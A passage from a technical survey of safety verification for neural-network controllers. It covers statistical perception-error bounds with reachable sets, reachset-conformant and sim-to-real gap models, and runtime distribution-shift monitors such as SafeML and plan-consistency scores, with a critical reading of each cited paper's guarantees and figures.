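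This method draws the image with an explicit rule, unlike the learned image generator of Ma and colleagues, so the bounds contain every image the rule can produce. However, the engineer must divide the scene into objects that move in known ways, which is possible in a simple simulation but much harder on a road with shadows, rain and other traffic.

### Combining a statistical bound with reachable sets

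Geng and colleagues treat the perception network as a sensor that reports the true value plus an error v, without modelling the camera. They measure v in recorded runs and give the reachability program only a bound on it. In the two-neuron example, if the controller reads x + v instead of x, the next state is 0.2x − v. If v stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the reachable set shrinks from [−1, 1] and settles near [−0.125, 0.125]. If the bound on v holds throughout at least 95% of runs, at least 95% of runs stay inside the computed sets.

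The bound comes from conformal prediction and has to hold for the entire run. Bounding each step separately is wasteful, because 95% confidence over a run of 90 steps would require about 99.94% at every step, and so at least 1,799 calibration runs. Geng and colleagues noticed that the error depends more on where the car is than on the time. For instance, a laser scanner is less reliable near a corner. They divide the states into regions and compute a bound for each. When a reachable set extends over several regions, the program follows each part separately and merges similar parts to limit computing time.

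They compared this with an existing method that sets a bound for each time step. In Mountain Car, the benchmark with the weak car in a valley, a neural controller uses a position that another network estimates from blurred images. The second test is a small racing car with a laser scanner and a neural perception system, but its controller is a simple steering rule. The table shows the smallest sets that each method achieved:

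| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time step |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Racing car: total area of the sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: verified distance to the wall | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |
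| Racing car: test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |

The regions clearly improved the result for Mountain Car, though they took five times the computing time, but hardly changed the area for the racing car. Computing all the sets took days in both tests, so the method is suited to checks before deployment.

The combined guarantee is weaker than an ordinary reachability proof. The sets include every allowed start, but the bound on the perception error averages over random starts, so the bound may not hold for a rare start. The guarantee also applies only to images like those in the recorded runs. The Mountain Car images had a particular blur, so a dirty lens would require new data.

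### The proof concerns a model

A reachability proof applies only to the equations the engineer gave the program. Samari and colleagues note that accurate models are often unavailable and that existing models tend to be incomplete or too complex to use. In the two-neuron example, suppose the real machine multiplies its state by 1.25 at each step instead of 1.2. The next state is then 0.25x, so some starts lead to a state outside [−0.2, 0.2], even though the proof correctly rules this out for the model.

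The engineer can add an unknown term w to the model:

x′ = 1.2x + u + w

If w may take any value between −0.05 and 0.05, the reachable set grows to [−0.25, 0.25] and contains every next state of the real machine. The practical problem is finding a range for w that is large enough to cover the machine's behavior but small enough for a useful proof.

#### Models that enclose the test data

A model is reachset-conformant to a machine if, for every allowed start and input, the model's reachable sets contain everything the machine can do. Any safety property that follows from these sets then also holds for the machine. The conformance is one-sided because the model may allow behaviour that the machine never shows. If the model describes only the machine, the analysis can also include the original neural controller.

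Tests cannot establish this for every input. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore require it only for recorded tests and calculate how well it carries over to new ones. They start with an ordinary model, add unknown terms at several places, and use linear programming to find ranges for these terms. The ranges must be large enough for the reachable sets to contain every recorded measurement, and the program keeps the sets as small as possible. If a new test is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the average probability that the sets contain it is at least

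1 − (number of fitted parameters)/(number of tests + 1)

Lützow and colleagues tried this on a car brake on a test bench. They used six braking tests under different temperatures and surface conditions to determine the ranges of six unknown parameters. The resulting sets contained the measurements of two further tests. But with six parameters and six tests, the formula guarantees a probability of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Reaching 95% would take 119 tests. They acknowledge that useful guarantees need considerably more tests than they had. All their tests used the same pressure command, so the guarantee would not extend to a driver who pumps the brake.

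The example also shows how a software update can invalidate a model. After the researchers doubled a setting in the pressure controller, measurements from a new braking test fell outside the old reachable sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They enlarged the ranges until the sets contained the new measurements. This fixes the model for that test, but one test after the change is not enough for a statistical guarantee.

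Their main theorem is that connecting reachset-conformant models of a machine's parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole machine. If a machine has three parts that each come in four versions, engineers can analyse 12 parts instead of 64 complete machines. However, the combined sets are larger than those of a model fitted to the whole machine, and the combined model has the fitted parameters of all its parts. For the brake, Lützow and colleagues joined a neural-network model of the hydraulic unit with a model of the friction. The two models have 21 ranges in total, so eight tests give no guarantee, and a 95% guarantee would take 419 tests.

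#### Simulation-gap functions

A single error range can be unnecessarily wide if the model is accurate in most states and poor in a few. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) use a function γ(x, u) of the state and command to bound the difference between the next state in a simple model and the average next state in a detailed simulator with random noise. To find γ, they choose a grid of states, run the simulator 1,000 times for every state and command on the grid, and fit a function above the observed differences. They then add an allowance for sampling error and for states between the grid points. A controller for the simple model has to meet the specification despite errors of up to γ.

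In one test, a wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on an earlier gap function, which did not account for the simulator's noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one start. With the new function, the robot collided in none of 1,000 runs. This is good evidence that the new controller avoids collisions from that start in that simulator.

The formal guarantee is much weaker. It gives about 96% confidence that the average trajectory reaches the target and avoids the obstacles, but it does not rule out collisions in individual runs. The proof also bounds the sampling error for one state and command at a time, but the controller needs a bound that holds for all states and commands at once.

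Another problem is that, with the published values, the robot can move at most 0.01 units per step, but γ allows a position error of about 0.112. If errors 11 times as large as the robot's own movements could push it in any direction, no controller could guarantee to avoid the obstacles. The absence of collisions therefore cannot follow from a worst-case proof with these values. Sangeerth and colleagues also assume that the simulator is close to reality, and leave measuring the gap on real machines to future work.

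#### Gaps measured on real robots

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap on hardware. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state one model step later with the prediction of a simple model. The largest of N measured differences is their estimate of the gap. The exact binomial bound for N runs without a failure then shows how often a new difference stays below this estimate:

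| Robot | Measurements | New differences below the largest one, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot in the Robotarium laboratory | 600 | at least 99.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 100 | at least 97% |

For the wheeled robot, the largest difference was 0.198. Akella and colleagues then added random errors of up to this size to every step of the simulation and adjusted the controllers until they had 95% confidence that at least 99% of simulated runs were safe. The simulated robots had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles.

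This result falls short of a guarantee for the real robot for two reasons. First, if the error exceeds its bound in 0.5% of steps, independently of earlier steps, 63% of 200-step runs contain at least one such error. Second, the simulation draws each error at random, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, whereas a worn wheel pulls the robot to the same side at every step. A reachable-set calculation that allows any error up to 0.198 would include the worn wheel, but its sets would grow much faster than the spread of the simulated runs.

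The controllers ran on the real robots without further adjustment and succeeded in all 40 reported runs of the wheeled robot and all 10 of the four-legged one. From these runs alone, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 7% for the wheeled robot and 26% for the four-legged one.

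## Watching for distribution shift after deployment

A controller that passed every check before deployment may later operate in conditions the checks did not cover, such as a dirty lens, worn brakes or heavier traffic. A monitor tests for such changes by comparing a window of recent observations with a stored reference, usually the training data. If a statistical distance between the two exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or a backup controller can take over.

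### SafeML

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, proposed a monitor of this kind for classifiers, which assign each input to a category. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, store the distribution function of every input variable for each category in the training data.
2. In use, collect a window of recent inputs and sort them by the category the classifier chose.
3. Compute the distance between the window and the training data for that category, using the KS distance or a relative such as the Kuiper, Anderson–Darling or Wasserstein distance.
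4. Continue if the distance is small, collect more data if it is borderline, and hand over to a person or another system if it is large.

Nobody labels the inputs during use, so the monitor can't count the classifier's errors. It relies on the assumption that accuracy falls as the distance grows. Aslansefat and colleagues support this assumption with correlations rather than a proof, and they acknowledge that some classifiers stay accurate despite a shift.

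They also used the distances to estimate accuracy, and the estimates were furthest off when the classifier performed worst. One test used XOR data, in which the category depends on how two variables combine and neither is informative alone. In its worst trial, a linear classifier was only 51% accurate, but the KS distance gave an estimate of 77% and the Anderson–Darling distance gave 90%.

### Choosing the window and the threshold

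The original method left both the window size and the threshold to the user. In *Keep your Distance* (2022), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues chose the window size by power analysis, which calculates how many observations a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. They tested the method on a classifier that recognises safe, moderate and dangerous driving in the CARLA simulator. The analysis called for 91 observations, which they raised to 120. At 30 frames per second, that is four seconds of data, during which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres.

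The threshold started at the measured distance between misclassified test data and the training data, then rose in small steps until the monitor separated good windows from bad ones. A good window had at least 80% correct classifications, and a bad window had no correct ones. Separating these two groups is easier than the monitor's task in actual use, because a window with 40% errors belongs to neither group.

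They found a suitable threshold for every distance except KS, which Aslansefat and colleagues had judged the most effective overall. Random error may explain this. In the full test set, using the classifier they chose for the evaluation, the average KS distance from the training data was 0.019 for correctly classified data and 0.083 for misclassified data. In a typical window of 120 independent observations, random error alone produces a distance of about 0.076. Successive frames are far from independent, so the true error is probably larger. All the distances performed much worse with dangerous drivers than with moderate ones.

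The method worked better on photographs of traffic signs. Farhad and colleagues left one type of sign out of the training data and computed distances using the network's last layer instead of the raw pixels. The distances then completely separated correct from incorrect classifications, mostly because the errors involved the missing sign.

*Q-SafeML* (2025) lists later extensions of SafeML to time series, regression and the inner layers of networks. It notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. However, the paper still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

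### From classifiers to controllers

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to the control of a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together. SafeML still checks a classifier, which reads speed-limit signs. A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, takes SafeML's result as an input along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors.

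For a vehicle driving below the speed limit, an alarm raised the probability of the state "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%. The system then switched to a simpler form of cruise control, even though the speed and distance were acceptable. In a table of ten cases, the monitor raised eight alarms, two of them for signs the classifier had read correctly. The paper's text describes the two cases without an alarm as misread signs, but its table lists both as correct.

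The false-alarm rate could be high. The monitor compares the colours in one image with those in all training images of the predicted sign. A single image usually has a narrower range of brightness than the full set, so it may look unusual even if the classifier reads it correctly. The experiment concentrated on misread signs, so it does not show how often correctly read signs trigger an alarm.

*SMARLA* (2023) monitors a controller more directly, without measuring distances between inputs. It predicts a reinforcement-learning agent's safety violations from its Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the future reward for each action.

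### A traffic light in Orem, Utah

Tonguz and Taschin measured how a controller's performance changes with a statistical distance computed on its inputs. They used a simulator with real traffic counts to train a reinforcement-learning agent to run the traffic lights at a four-way intersection in Orem, Utah. The agent observes how many vehicles are waiting within 30 metres for each of the eight signal phases, which lights are on, and how long they have been on. Every second it chooses which pair of phases gets a green light, and its reward is the number of vehicles that cross.

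The training data came from 7 to 8 am on one Tuesday in March 2023, when 3,978 vehicles arrived. Tonguz and Taschin then tested the agent on other hours of the same day:

| Hour | Reported KS distance from training | Vehicles that got through | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

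Travel time doubled between the two afternoon hours although the statistical distance hardly changed. The distance compares only the share of vehicles in each phase, so it stays at zero if traffic doubles in every phase. To separate the effects of mix and volume, Tonguz and Taschin created 91 synthetic scenarios by combining seven mixes of movements with 13 traffic volumes from 4,000 to 7,000 vehicles an hour. On average, travel time rose by 42% with an increase of 0.02 in the distance (rounded up to about 50% in the abstract) and by 76% with an extra 500 vehicles an hour. A monitor for this intersection therefore has to track volume as well as the mix.

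The reported distance is also not the KS distance by the paper's own formula, which takes the largest difference between the shares of any one phase:

D = max over phases i of |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|

Here p_A(i) and p_B(i) are the shares of vehicles in phase i in the two scenarios. The KS distance would compare running totals of these shares. If the first four phases each gain 2 percentage points and the last four each lose 2, the formula gives 0.02, but the KS distance is 0.08. An advantage of the formula is that it doesn't depend on the order of the phases. However, one of the paper's figures shows the gap between distribution functions, so it is unclear which quantity the paper used.

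The scale is uncertain too. In the description of the 91 scenarios, the distance rises from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, but in an appendix the steps are 0.02. The sum of the absolute differences in share at the first step is 0.12 in the appendix. If one phase's share had changed by 0.1, that sum would be at least 0.2, so steps of 0.02 are more plausible.

Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a city could stop using the agent when the distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. This threshold comes from one agent, one intersection and one training hour. They did not train a second agent on the new mixes, so part of the delay may arise because those mixes are harder for any controller.

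Travel time measures performance, not safety. The simulator offers the agent only valid actions and manages the yellow and red phases itself, so the agent can't, for example, give a green light to a phase that is still changing to red. These rules apply however far the traffic departs from the training data. The study therefore shows that a shift can cause congestion but provides no evidence about collisions.

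### Alarms tied to the task

A monitor can avoid alarms about harmless changes by measuring the cost of each run directly. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, define a relevant shift as one that raises a robot's expected cost, a number between 0 and 1. They train the controller with a method that also gives an upper bound C̄ on its expected cost under training conditions, valid with probability 1 − δ. After n trials in new conditions, the monitor raises an alarm if

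average cost − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) > C̄

The square root allows for bad luck in the new trials, and the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

In one experiment by Farid and colleagues, a robot arm had learned to grasp mugs. A failed grasp had a cost of 1, and C̄ was 0.10 with δ = 0.01. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, δ′ is 0.04 and the allowance for ten grasps is 0.40, so the alarm requires at least six failures in ten. An exact binomial calculation with the same δ′ would require only four. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the monitor detected the change after four grasps in simulation and three on the real arm.

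Their other experiment tested a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. They compared the cost-based method with two monitors that look for unusual network outputs. In a new arrangement of obstacles that left the drone's expected cost almost unchanged, the two monitors raised an alarm in 100% and 98.6% of tests, while the cost-based method did so in 0.1%. With a strong fan blowing at the real drone, the cost-based method raised an alarm even though wind does not appear in a depth image. But when they narrowed the gaps between real obstacles, ten flights were not enough for it to raise an alarm at the 95% level.

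The monitor can also output "no worse than in training" or "unknown". It would still return "unknown" after ten successful grasps in a row. If the permitted error rates are the same in both directions, it needs at least 161 grasps to return "no worse than in training", even if all of them succeed.

### Controlling false alarms over the whole deployment

A cost-based monitor can warn only after the robot has incurred the costs. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but doesn't affect performance until it falls out. They therefore monitor the inputs, and they limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole deployment. Testing every four-second window separately at the 1% level would produce about nine false alarms an hour even without a shift.

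The method pairs each new observation with an old one, and a neural network guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, the guess is right half the time. A number M starts at 1 and is multiplied by about 1.46 after each correct guess and by about 0.54 after each wrong one. Without a shift, the average factor is 1, so the probability that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, by the same argument as for N-SCORE. An alarm that goes off when M reaches 100 needs at least 13 new observations.

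The test used simulated aircraft that taxi along a runway by camera. Each observation was one random image from a separate taxi run, to keep the observations independent. The network's training images came from the morning and afternoon, and the new ones from the evening as it grew dark:

| Monitor | Average delay (taxi runs) | Shifts missed in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials without a shift |
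|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 14.45 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier conformal method, raw images | 161.18 | 34 | 2 |
| Earlier conformal method, learned features | 37.44 | 1 | 1 |

In a test on a real robot that practises docking with a spacecraft, researchers covered a little more of the visual target after each run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30. The two earlier methods gave no warning before the failure.

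The method is less suited to small shifts. M tends to shrink unless the network guesses right more than 62% of the time, so a shift that lets it guess right only 60% of the time will usually not raise an alarm. The method suits gradual changes, or a large fleet that collects many runs before the change becomes dangerous. Luo and colleagues say it is not meant for sudden events within a run.

### Comparing a robot's successive plans

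Many recent robot controllers plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so a monitor can compare each new plan with the previous one during a run. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for this comparison. The paper's controllers choose plans at random, so the monitor draws many plans at each step and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the old and new distributions of the overlapping actions. It adds up these values over the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

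Comparing distributions matters because a robot may have two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Two individual plans can therefore differ widely even when the controller's distribution over plans has not changed. Agia and colleagues found that a simpler distance that did not compare distributions worked much worse in a task with several good options.

In a simulated task in which two robot arms close a box, monitoring with the MMD score detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Some of the boxes had sizes outside the training data. Three monitors, which measured how unfamiliar the robot's observations were, raised an alarm in every successful run with those boxes.

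The score works poorly when the robot consistently follows a bad plan. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it detected only 44% of failures. Adding a vision-language model that checks video of the run raised detection to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, a version of the consistency score computed with a KL divergence detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The threshold came from only ten runs, so the conformal guarantee could limit false alarms to 9% at best, not the intended 5%.

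*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) corrects a robot instead of stopping it when the MMD score crosses a threshold. Vision-language models suggest a better movement, and the controller blends it into its next plan. Querying the models took about 12 seconds with the largest one, which is too slow to do at every step. Average success on seven simulated tasks rose from 67.1% to 72.2%. On six household tasks with a mobile robot, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 2.2. These results measure the alarm and the correction together, so they do not show how accurate the alarm was.

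Newer monitors reduce the computation or add other signals. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) and *ActProbe* (2026) compare a single plan at each step with the plan from the previous step. *VLA-FAIL* divides the mismatch by the robot's speed, because the same error matters more in slow, precise movements, and smooths the result heavily over time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) still samples many plans, but measures how widely they scatter at one moment. It combines this measure with a score for unfamiliar observations.

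### What an operator can conclude

An alarm from an input monitor is evidence that the inputs have changed, but the controller may handle the new ones well. A cost-based alarm is evidence that performance has fallen. Neither alarm identifies the cause. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five possible sources of a shift: the starting states, the observations, the way the controller carries out its policy, the machine's dynamics and the reward. They leave identifying an unknown source from data to future research. An operator therefore has to investigate before deciding whether to clean a camera, repair a brake or retrain the network.

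The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of failures and raises a false alarm in 6% of successful runs, as in the box-closing task. If the robot fails in one run out of 100, then 10,000 runs produce 99 correct alarms and 594 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. If a third of runs fail, about nine alarms in ten are correct.

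If an input monitor raises no alarm, that rules out only large shifts. Suppose a monitor compares 120 independent observations of one variable with a known training distribution and raises an alarm when the KS distance exceeds 0.124, the threshold for the 5% significance level. If there is no alarm, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true distance is below about 0.25. A new condition that affects 1% of observations would be absent from the 120 observations about 30% of the time. The monitor also cannot detect faults the controller already had under training conditions.

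Even a correct alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough and the backup works in the new conditions. In the platoon, for example, switching to simpler cruise control helps if the camera has misread a sign, but not if fog has also blocked the distance sensor that the cruise control uses.
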